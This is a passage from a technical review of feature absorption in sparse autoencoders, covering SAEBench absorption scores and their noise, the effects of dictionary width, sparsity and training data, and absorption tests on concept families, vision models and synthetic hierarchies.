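The probe can cause a third error, which a higher $\tau_{pa}$ or $\tau_{ps}$ would only partly prevent. A child such as "short" occurs only on S-words, so a classifier trained to recognise S-words may include a little of the "short" direction. In the two-feature model with the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the difference between the average activation with the parent and the average without it is $f_1 + 0.2f_2$. If this were the probe direction, a perfectly clean dictionary would score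 $0.2/1.2 \approx 0.17$ on every input that contains the child. Logistic regression will usually tilt the probe less than this, but the amount depends on training time and regularisation.

The condition $M < A$ makes the score jump. With $A = 10$ and $O = 3$, a token scores 0.23 if the main latents contribute 9.9 and zero if they contribute 10.1. The condition also leaves out the decoder's constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. If the offset contributes $-3$ along the probe direction, the latents have to contribute 13 to reproduce a projection of 10. The main latents could then contribute 10 and the others 3, and the token would score zero even though the other latents supply almost a quarter of the latents' total.

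It is hard to say how much these errors matter in practice. *SAEBench* found less absorption at higher L0, so small chance contributions can't fully explain the score. If they dominated it, SAEs with more active latents should score worse, because they would have more of these contributions. A direct test would be to recompute a letter's score, replacing $u$ with another letter's probe direction for the other latents. If $O$ barely changed, most of it would be noise.

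Both measures also fail to account for how well the main latent detects its letter. The $k$-sparse procedure always returns at least one latent, even when the dictionary has none for the letter, as in the very sparse ReLU SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined. Word-specific latents then supply the letter's direction on most tokens, so both measures can be high even though there was no general latent to absorb from. Researchers could reveal such cases by publishing the main latent's F1 score, which the procedure already computes, next to the absorption score.

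The direction of the scale is also easy to misread. SAEBench charts show one minus the absorption score, so that higher is better as in its other tests, whereas Chanin and colleagues plot the rate itself. A value of 0.95 on an SAEBench chart means an absorption score of 0.05.

### What the released software reports

The SAEBench paper defines one absorption score, but the SAEBench software produces two. A results file on Hugging Face, from an April 2025 run on a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lists a mean absorption fraction of 0.052 and a mean "full absorption" score of 0.037. Like the original rate, the full absorption score is a count of tokens divided by the probe's true positives. Judging by its name, it covers tokens on which the main latents do not activate, and it presumably uses projection instead of ablation.

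The figures for four of the letters show how the two scores relate.

| Letter | Probe's true positives | Fully absorbed tokens | Full-absorption rate | Mean absorption fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2,766 | 358 | 0.129 | 0.207 |
| S | 2,860 | 160 | 0.056 | 0.084 |
| A | 2,644 | 18 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| V | 795 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0 |

The values for C and S look as expected, since the fraction counts partial as well as full absorption, but the values for A and V do not. Under the published formula, a token whose main latents are inactive scores 1 if any other latent contributes a positive amount. The four fully absorbed V-words alone should therefore bring the letter's mean fraction to at least 0.005, but the file gives exactly zero. The fraction is also lower than the full rate for B, E, Q and Z.

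This run therefore can't have used the published values of $\tau_{pa}$, $\tau_{ps}$ and $A_{\max}$ in the way the paper describes. The most likely explanation is that the code applied a stricter test to the fraction than to the full rate, such as a higher minimum cosine. Most of the known absorbing latents have cosines between 0.05 and 0.15, so a cut-off in that range would count some of them toward the full rate but not the fraction. The configuration saved with the run can't confirm this, because it lists the F1 threshold (0.03) and the largest $k$ (10), which both match the paper, but omits $\tau_{pa}$, $\tau_{ps}$ and $A_{\max}$.

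A stricter test would make the released scores more reliable, because it would remove most of the chance contributions described above. But anyone who writes their own version from the paper's formula would probably get higher scores than the released ones for the same SAE. The run was separate from the paper's experiments, so it doesn't show which settings produced the paper's charts.

According to PyPI's *SAE Bench* page for version 0.6.0, the package's default configurations match the paper's, and a frozen branch of the code is available for reproducing the published results. Because the saved configuration omits the three settings in question, matching defaults in the configuration file don't guarantee that two absorption scores are comparable. It is safest to score every SAE in a comparison with the same version of the code. This is practical because the absorption test takes about 26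 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after 33 minutes of preparation that all the SAEs can share.

The main numbers in the file are averages over letters, although the paper describes an average over tokens. The letter X, with 103 true positives, therefore counts as much as S, with 2,860. Weighting by tokens would raise the mean fraction from 0.052 to about 0.057, and C alone would account for about 30% of the total. A single heavily absorbed letter can noticeably change the result under either average.

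Hugging Face also hosts a run on an SAE from layer 23 of the same model, with the same F1 threshold and random seed. The original rate could not have scored that SAE, and the main practical argument for using projections is that they can score more SAEs.

### The 2026 benchmark audit

An absorption score is useful for choosing between SAEs only if the differences between their scores are larger than the noise. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench that checked whether six of its tests meet this condition. Two are versions of sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify labelled text. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) ablates the latents tied to a misleading cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents tied to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes are unaffected. Another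 tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. The last tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject, such as Paris, without changing others.

In the first part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with a different random seed each time, so any variation had to come from the test.

| Test | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
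| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 23% | 0.083 |

The second part used the 35 SAEs described earlier, which Chanin trained on synthetic data. Sparse probing scores mostly rose with the quality of the SAE's directions. TPP with 10 latents ablated had essentially no correlation with that quality, and SCR with 500 latents ablated had a correlation of $-0.64$ with it. Even with the usual 10 latents ablated, a perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

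In the third part, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents ablated got worse as training went on. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, to see whether the tests could separate similar SAEs. Only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants by more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

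The audit leaves out the absorption score on the grounds that it detects one specific fault and doesn't measure general quality. This is a fair reason to skip checking whether the score improves during training, because absorption lowers the training loss, so an accurate absorption score might well get worse as an SAE trains. It isn't a reason to skip repeating the test with five seeds, which would have been as informative for absorption as for the other tests.

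### Estimating the noise in an absorption score

Without that experiment, the noise has to be estimated from other evidence. The April 2025 file lists standard deviations of 0.053 for the fraction and 0.035 for the full rate. These measure the spread across the 26 letters for a single SAE and a single seed, so they are not error bars on either score.

The per-letter counts can be used to estimate one source of noise, the random selection of test tokens. If tokens were independent, the average full-absorption rate of 0.037 would have a standard error of about 0.0014, or 4% of its value. The true standard error is somewhat larger because variants of a word, such as "short" and "SHORT", tend to be absorbed together.

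A new seed can also change which latents count as main. For example, a second latent that raises a letter's F1 score by 0.029 under one seed and 0.031 under another changes from an absorbing latent to a main latent. By the earlier calculation, such a latent covers about 4% of the letter's tokens, so the letter's score could move by around 0.04. The average over 26 letters would move by less than 0.002.

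Retraining the SAE probably matters more. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that training runs differing only in their seed share about 30% of their features. One run may produce a latent for "short" and the next may not, and without such a latent the word can't be absorbed in the same way. *SAEBench* trained its SAEs on identical data in identical order, which makes the comparison between architectures fairer but doesn't show how much a second run would differ.

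The spread across letters gives a very rough estimate of how much the average score varies between training runs. If each letter's full-absorption rate varied independently between runs by as much as the rates vary across letters, the average would vary by about $0.035/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.007$. Two SAEs' scores would then have to differ by about 0.02, more than half of this SAE's score, for the difference to mean much. The estimate is too high if some letters have more absorption in every run, and too low if a new seed shifts all the letters together.

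Small gaps between single SAEs are therefore weak evidence, but the largest differences between architectures are probably real. *SAEBench* lists absorption and SCR among the tests that show clear differences, with hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka ahead by 30–40%. However, the audit later found that SCR can rank SAEs wrongly, so a large gap doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it should. There is stronger evidence that the absorption score is valid, because ablation confirmed the effect in individual cases such as "short".

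For new comparisons, PyPI's page recommends training several SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200 alongside matching baselines. Many of the scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a difference in sparsity can look like a better method when SAEs are compared at only one L0. Each sparsity level also requires a separate training run, so a lead that recurs at most levels is unlikely to come from one lucky seed.

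## How absorption varies with width, sparsity, layer and model

Absorption usually increases with dictionary width and with sparsity. Chanin and colleagues found both trends when they computed the original absorption rate for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested absorbed some first-letter features.

*SAEBench* found the same trends with its projection-based score. The team behind it trained more than 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The SAEs covered seven architectures:

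- standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty
- TopK
- BatchTopK
- JumpReLU
- Matryoshka
- Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly
- P-annealing SAEs, whose penalty moves from L1 towards L0 during training

Absorption increased with width in every type of SAE tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It generally decreased as L0 rose. P-annealing SAEs consistently showed less absorption than Gated SAEs but preserved the model's predictions less well, so good reconstruction did not reliably indicate low absorption.

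### How much width and L0 matter

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report the size of these effects in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four of the architectures on 500 million tokens of web text and scored them with SAEBench's default settings. Their tables list one minus the absorption score. The values below are the absorption scores themselves, so a higher number means more absorption.

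These are the results for ReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both SAEs in a row had the same L1 coefficient.

| L0, 16,384 latents | Absorption score | L0, 65,536 latents | Absorption score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 0.274 | 107 | 0.518 |
| 163 | 0.254 | 220 | 0.503 |
| 271 | 0.209 | 378 | 0.436 |
| 564 | 0.110 | 804 | 0.300 |
| 914 | 0.058 | 1,332 | 0.279 |
| 1,290 | 0.053 | 1,924 | 0.212 |

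At an L0 of about 160, quadrupling the width roughly doubles the score, from 0.25 to just over 0.5. Comparing SAEs within a row understates the effect of width, because the wider SAE also has a higher L0, which should have lowered its score.

A higher L0 reduces absorption in these SAEs, but only at values too high to be considered sparse. In the narrower dictionary, absorption falls to 0.05 with about 1,300 active latents per token, which is more than half the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

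The other architectures respond much sooner. The next table compares SAEs with an L0 of roughly 80 to 110 against SAEs with about twice as many active latents.

| Model and width | Architecture | Score at lower L0 | Score at higher L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 | ReLU | 0.274 | 0.254 |
| | JumpReLU | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 | ReLU | 0.518 | 0.503 |
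| | JumpReLU | 0.271 | 0.128 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.250 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-8B, 65,536 | ReLU | 0.606 | 0.578 |
| | JumpReLU | 0.167 | 0.059 |
| | BatchTopK | 0.120 | 0.129 |

Doubling L0 more than halved the score in five of the six JumpReLU and BatchTopK comparisons and barely changed it in the ReLU comparisons. This is roughly what we would expect from the incentives derived earlier, because weakening an L1 penalty leaves the incentive to absorb in place, while a larger $k$ reduces it. The Qwen3-8B BatchTopK result doesn't fit this pattern, but each entry comes from a single training run, and a difference of 0.009 is well within the likely noise.

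Increasing width raises absorption but improves reconstruction and interpretability only slightly. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of about 80, moving from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised absorption from 0.093 to 0.250. The share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserves rose from 98.7% to 99.0%, and the score for how accurately written descriptions predict a latent's activity rose from 0.821 to 0.831. The narrower SAE is therefore probably the better starting point for finding a latent for a general concept, though finding latents for individual words may require the wider one.

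### Layers and letters

Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in absorption across layers, but they covered only the first two-thirds of the model, where their ablation-based rate works. *SAEBench* extends the evidence on width to later layers, using Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. It tested layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and absorption again worsened with width. Changing the layer is therefore not a reliable way to avoid absorption, and the layer usually has to suit the behaviour under study anyway.

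Absorption rates vary much more between letters than between layers. Chanin and colleagues plotted the rate for each letter separately and found that the letters absorbed varied widely between SAEs. This plausibly depends a lot on which words happen to get their own latents in a particular training run. If the cause were that some letters are harder to represent, the same letters should stand out in every SAE.

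A dictionary with low average absorption over 26 letters may still absorb a particular concept heavily. In the April 2025 results file discussed earlier, the score for C was about four times the average. A user who cares about one concept therefore needs to test that concept.

In Gemma Scope, sparser SAEs also split a letter into several main latents more often. The absorption rate already allows for these splits, so they can't explain why sparser SAEs have higher rates. But because of them, a user of a sparser SAE has more latents to find before deciding that a concept is missing.

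### Other models, and why weak ones are hard to test

To check whether absorption was specific to Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. All of these SAEs absorbed first-letter features too. However, the results don't show which model is more prone to absorption, because sparsity also varied across models and layers. The L1 SAEs all used the same penalty coefficient, which produced L0 values of 25 to 50 on Qwen2 and 27 to 110 on Llama.

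*SAEBench* reports substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B in all the tests that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that a small model represents concepts such as spelling and professions less robustly.

In the tables from Ghosh and colleagues, ReLU SAEs on Pythia still absorb more when they are wider or sparser. But their scores are high, at 0.440 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 163, compared with 0.254 on Gemma-2-2B for the same width and L0.

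Pythia's higher score doesn't show that its SAEs absorb nearly twice as much, because the score is a ratio and is more sensitive to noise when the model represents a letter weakly. In the earlier example, the main latent contributed 9 of the letter's 10 units, and 4 units of chance contributions gave a score of 0.31. If the model represented the letter only a fifth as strongly and the main latent still contributed 90% of it (1.8 of 2 units), the same chance contributions would give a score of $4/5.8 \approx 0.69$.

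Chance contributions to the score are also probably larger in Pythia-160M. Its activation vectors have 768 dimensions, compared with 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1.7 times as large. A letter without its own latent can inflate the score too, as explained earlier.

A bigger model doesn't consistently score better either. At the lower L0 values in the table above, Qwen3-8B has a higher score than Gemma-2-2B for ReLU SAEs but a lower one for JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The test is most useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model.

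### More training data does not remove absorption

Ghosh and colleagues set out to learn how much data SAEs need. They kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations, which gave training sets of 5, 25 and 50 million, and compared the results with the full 500 million. These are some of the absorption scores on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
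| ReLU, 16,384 latents, L0 about 84 | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.274 |
| ReLU, 65,536 latents, L0 about 105 | 0.412 | 0.490 | 0.498 | 0.518 |
| BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, L0 about 80 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.093 |
| BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, L0 about 160 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

ReLU SAEs trained on more data showed more absorption. Across 12 combinations of width and penalty, the full-data SAEs scored 0.098 higher on average than those trained on 5 million activations and 0.030 higher than those trained on 50 million. Both differences were statistically significant. BatchTopK had only four combinations, and none of the differences was significant. The last two rows of the table vary by a few hundredths with no clear trend, which gives some idea of the noise.

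Training on 500 million activations instead of 5 million raised the average absorption score of the ReLU autoencoders by about 0.06 at the smaller width and 0.13 at the larger. An increase is unsurprising, since absorption lowers the training loss and rare words need enough examples before they get their own latents.

The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed across budgets, but also describes each selected activation as used only once. These can't both be true, because in batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs were that short, the result may be due more to training time than to the amount of data.

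Stopping training early is a poor way to reduce absorption in either case, because the SAE has not yet settled on its features. Ghosh and colleagues compared the latents of each smaller run with those of the full run and counted a pair as matching if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 5 million activations, only 28% of latents in the ReLU SAE and 2% in the BatchTopK SAE met this threshold.

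### Choosing an L0

Absorption decreases as L0 rises, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE mixes features together if its L0 is either too low or too high, so the highest available L0 may not be the best choice.

Their smallest experiment had five features, each present in 40% of samples, so the average sample contained two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of that direction. This is closer to hedging than to absorption, because each feature can occur without the others.

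A larger version has 50 features, 11 of them present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. The SAE with an L0 of 5 reconstructed its inputs better than a dictionary of the true features at the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. Reconstruction error can therefore be misleading when choosing between sparse dictionaries.

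To find a suitable L0 without labels, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. Mixing makes decoder directions overlap, so this average should be lowest when the features are cleanest. In the 50-feature experiment, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 it selected coincided with the best sparse-probing results. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

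In practice, this agrees with the absorption results only up to a point. The measure also can't be used to confirm that a dictionary is free of absorption, because absorption raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ in the same way as other kinds of mixing, and some absorption may remain even at the L0 where the average is lowest.

Raising L0 also has drawbacks. Letter latents in Gemma Scope become less precise, which matters if they are to serve as detectors. In the narrower ReLU dictionaries from Ghosh and colleagues, the score for written descriptions fell from 0.849 at an L0 of 84 to 0.712 at 1,290. A moderate increase lowered that score much less, from 0.821 at an L0 of 80 to 0.800 at 160 in the narrower BatchTopK dictionary. *SAEBench* suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise between its tests.

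### Comparing released dictionaries

Comparisons of absorption scores have to hold L0 roughly constant. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible. With 50 million activations and 65,536 latents, a BatchTopK SAE trained this way scored 0.340, against 0.117 for one trained on a random selection. But the first SAE had an L0 of 60 and the second an L0 of 81, so some of the gap, and perhaps much of it, could come from sparsity rather than from the choice of data.

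The L0 in a dictionary's name isn't always accurate enough for this purpose. On Pythia-160M, BatchTopK SAEs trained with $k = 80$ had a measured L0 of 125 with 16,384 latents and 268 with 65,536. The discrepancy is usually smaller for Gemma Scope. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE with a nominal L0 of 107 averaged about 118 active latents on Wikipedia text. Measuring L0 on the text of interest takes little compute and avoids the problem.

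Newer public collections include Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports reconstruction results for six Qwen Scope SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B-Base, but reconstruction is a poor substitute for an absorption score. The Qwen3-8B results above are the closest guide, with scores from 0.06 to 0.61 at the same width, depending on architecture and L0. Users of these collections would do better to test two or three candidate SAEs for absorption than to infer a score from the model's name.

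If every candidate absorbs the concept, adjusting the chosen SAE afterwards is unlikely to help much. Lowering a latent's firing threshold raises L0 but leaves the parent's direction in the child's decoder. Further training at a higher L0 may not be enough either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started their 50-feature SAE at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, but many latents stayed wrong. An SAE that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 recovered the features. Their experiment had no strict hierarchy, so it doesn't establish that the same holds for absorption, but it does give a reason to approach the target L0 from above when training a new SAE.

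## Measuring absorption on hierarchies other than spelling

Almost every absorption score so far comes from one task, identifying a word's first letter. If spelling is an unusual kind of hierarchy, those scores could be a poor guide to absorption in the concepts people want to monitor. Several studies from 2026 use other hierarchies, such as weekdays, countries, fruit and the contents of photographs, but they don't all define "absorption" the same way.

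### The case for and against first letters

Chanin and colleagues had complete spelling labels for every token in the vocabulary, so they could compute a latent's precision and recall exactly. Labels for meaning are rarely as clean. "Jordan" can be a country or a basketball player, so someone has to read the sentence to decide whether a "country" latent should have fired. Spelling is also easier to study because each letter has a clear probe direction with only one or a few latents close to it, and because the model can answer in a single token, which makes ablations easy to score.

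The incentive to absorb also exists outside spelling, since a "noun" feature accompanies "dog" just as a "starts with S" feature accompanies "short". But we can't predict from spelling results how much absorption to expect elsewhere, because spelling differs from most hierarchies in several ways.

The number of child concepts probably has a large effect on how absorption appears. Thousands of tokens start with S, and a dictionary has latents for only some of them. The "starts with S" latent therefore always has words left to fire on, and absorption appears as scattered gaps. There are only seven weekdays, and each could easily get its own latent. If all seven latents absorbed the "weekday" direction, the feature would be completely split, leaving no general latent to check for gaps.

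In the letter test, every child is a single token, and only one can be present at a time. The hierarchy is also just one level deep, whereas other hierarchies can have several levels, as when a poodle is a dog, a mammal and an animal. Spelling also has no exceptions, since "short" starts with S in every sentence, but "May" is only sometimes a month. According to the earlier calculation for leaky hierarchies, such exceptions should make absorption partial.

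In their geometric account of concepts, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the single-token condition. They kept letters as parents but used two-letter prefixes as children, such as "st" within "s", and required at least 20 training tokens for each prefix. In one case, absorption occurred on 35% of a letter's tokens, so the child doesn't have to be a single word. They also showed that absorption can be measured from labels and activations, without a probe. However, firing patterns alone aren't enough to determine whether the substitute latent writes the letter's direction.

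It is less clear how many latents in a trained SAE form hierarchies. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined 916 links in which one latent appeared to contain another. It classed a link as taxonomic only if the two latents shared at least four of their top eight tokens, and 99.6% of the links failed. It treated these as cases where one latent helped predict where the other would fire without being a more general version of it. However, "starts with S" and "short" would probably fail this test too. The top eight tokens for "starts with S" could easily be other S-words, and they can't include "short" if the "short" latent has fully absorbed the first-letter feature. The test therefore probably undercounts true hierarchies.

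First letters remain the usual test even for SAEs that learn explicit hierarchies, such as *Tree SAE* (2026).

### Concept families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) extended the test to ten concept families: weekdays, months, seasons, countries, US cities, languages, animals, colors, numbers and directions. Each family has 4 to 16 members. Dalili and Mahdavi collected natural occurrences of the members from the Pile, a large text dataset, and trained a linear probe for each family on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The probe's direction takes the place of "starts with S" in the letter test.

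A token counts as fully absorbed if it meets three conditions:

- Every main latent has an activation below $10^{-8}$.
- The other latent with the largest contribution supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe.
- That latent has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe.

The fractional score gives partial credit. It counts up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1, which together must supply at least 40% of the projection. Dalili and Mahdavi took both sets of thresholds from the letter benchmark. The fractional score's higher minimum cosine would explain the odd scores in the April 2025 results file.

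They compared three ordinary kinds of SAE with their own design, SASA, which sorts latents into groups. Each had 24,576 decoder columns. The table gives mean fractional absorption as a percentage, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
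| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

The three ordinary SAEs absorbed families more than letters at every sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption on letters, but the least of the three ordinary types on families at an L0 of 60 or 120. Their lower score at 120 is weak evidence, because the TopK score had a standard deviation of 18 points across seeds.

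High scores on families are somewhat surprising, because the scoring rule should hide many cases of absorption. In the letter test, a latent for one word almost never raises the F1 score by the 0.03 needed to join the main latents. But suppose a family has 16 equally common members and its general latent misses one of them. With perfect precision, adding that member's latent raises F1 from 0.968 to 1, a gain of 0.032, so the rule would count the absorbing latent as part of a harmless split. The gain is even larger in smaller families. Imperfect precision or unequal frequencies would weaken this effect, as would stopping early because the next latent in the ranking adds too little, which leaves later ones untested. It would still be risky to treat the difference between 22% and 53% for TopK as a measure of how much worse absorption is for meaning.

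### What grouping latents does

SASA's view of features allows for concepts that seem to occupy several directions, whereas the two-feature model of absorption gives each concept only one. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and a ring needs at least two dimensions.

An SAE that activates few latents at a time can represent a ring only by placing many separate directions around it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with one active latent and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, the number of latents needed for a $d$-dimensional feature grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$. Halving the permitted error doubles this bound for a two-dimensional feature and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional one. This kind of splitting involves no parent or child feature. Some of what the family test scores as absorption could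 come from it, because the latents spread around a ring would share the direction that all the months have in common.

Each SASA group has several encoder and decoder directions, six in the main GPT-2 experiment. For each token, the SAE computes the length of each group's activation vector, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. With 20 active groups of six, L0 is 120.

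Grouping removes the incentive for absorption within a group. Suppose one group contains both the "weekday" and "Monday" directions. On "Monday", the group uses both directions but counts only once toward the limit, so moving "weekday" into the "Monday" column would not free a slot. The incentive remains between groups, because if "Monday" has its own group, that group can still absorb "weekday" and free a slot.

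In the family test, the researchers scored each group as one unit, so the result doesn't depend on how the directions within a group are arranged. This scoring also helps SASA, because a six-column unit can cover more of a family than a one-column latent. When they cut the group size from six to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. With half as many columns and the same L0, absorption for groups of two was 51.4%, within the 50–52% range of the ordinary SAEs. Most of the improvement on families at this sparsity therefore depends on large groups. In the letter test, they scored single columns, and group size mattered less (13.9% for groups of two against 11.3% for groups of six).

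A group can also have a low absorption score without matching its family. The score covers only tokens that belong to the family, so firing on other tokens doesn't raise it. One GPT-2 group, for example, fired on days, months, years and seasons.

A classifier using a single group's activations identified which member of a family was present with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% using up to six BatchTopK latents. In Mistral-7B, removing the months group's directions from the activation lowered the probability that the model would name a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace left it unchanged. The model still named a month fairly often, so other directions must carry some of the same information.

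SASA reconstructed GPT-2's activations slightly less well than the others, preserving 98.7% of the model's predictive performance against at least 99.6%. Written descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA's groups less accurately (83.2% against 86–88%). The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because SASA was trained with normalised inputs and a gradual increase in learning rate at the start, and the ordinary SAEs had neither.

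### Soft absorption in vision models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for images, training six types on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents. The team had no list of parent and child concepts, so it inferred the hierarchy from which latents fired together.

It first set out what a good hierarchy requires. Each latent should track an understandable concept, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should resemble each other. The remaining requirements concern activations. If "tennis" is the parent and "tennis racket" a child, then:

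- "tennis" should fire whenever "tennis racket" does.
- It should usually fire at least as strongly.
- At least one child of "tennis" should often fire when "tennis" does.
- "Tennis" should fire more strongly when its active children do.

Hard absorption breaks the first requirement, because the parent's latent turns off. Grandien and colleagues also describe soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent's weakens as the child's strengthens. To detect it, they correlate the parent's activation with that of its strongest child across the images on which at least one child fires. The average correlation was positive for every type of SAE, but in each type a substantial number of parents had a negative correlation.

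The two-feature model predicts this pattern. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child strength $c$, a general latent with the encoder $f_1 - \delta f_2$ fires at

$$a - \delta c.$$

With $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the parent latent's activation falls from 0.75 to 0.25 as the child's strength rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Soft absorption can therefore be partial absorption seen across children of varying strength.

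But the correlation can miss partial absorption. If parent and child always have the same strength $a$, the general latent fires at $(1-\delta)a$, which rises with the child's strength even when $\delta$ is large. If the child's strength never changes, the correlation is undefined. This happened in Chanin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, where the general latent lost most of its activation while the child's latent stayed near 1.27.

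A negative correlation can also have other causes. For example, if preprocessing scales every image's activation vector to the same length, a stronger child leaves less of that length for the parent. The study measured only activations and didn't check whether the child's decoder contained the parent's direction, so soft absorption is best treated as a possible sign of absorption that needs a second test. A parent firing less strongly than its child is even weaker evidence, since this would also happen in an SAE without absorption whenever the child is the stronger feature.

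The study provides much less evidence about hard absorption because it linked two latents only if at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images where the parent also fired. A general latent that no longer fired on any of a child's images would have no link to that child and would never enter the analysis. The "starts with S" and "short" latents, for example, would count as unrelated. The scores therefore cover only hierarchies with little hard absorption, and soft absorption was a problem even in those.

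Some of the inferred hierarchies make sense. One places chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Another groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from captions. An egg isn't a kind of chicken, so these relations are looser than the strict implication in the proof.

Most SAEs produced only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits, which had over 1,100 latents at the third level or deeper. Its absorption scores showed no clear trend with depth. This suggests that the shallowness of the letter hierarchy may not matter, though there is little other evidence on the question.

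### HiPACE and the number of active children

HiPACE, by Zhang and colleagues, asks when an SAE should replace several children with one parent. In its synthetic data, described earlier, each child combines a shared parent direction $v$ with a perpendicular unit direction $r_i$ of its own:

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from each other. Children appear independently. When $k$ are present, the activation is their sum, which contains $k$ copies of $v$ plus $\alpha r_i$ for each child.

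One option is to give every child a latent. This reconstructs the activation exactly and costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. The other is to use a single latent for $v$, which costs $\lambda$ but loses everything specific to the children, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper once

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three active children, the threshold penalty is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At a penalty of 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with separate latents and $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$ with the parent alone. At a penalty of 0.3, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so separate latents give the lower loss.

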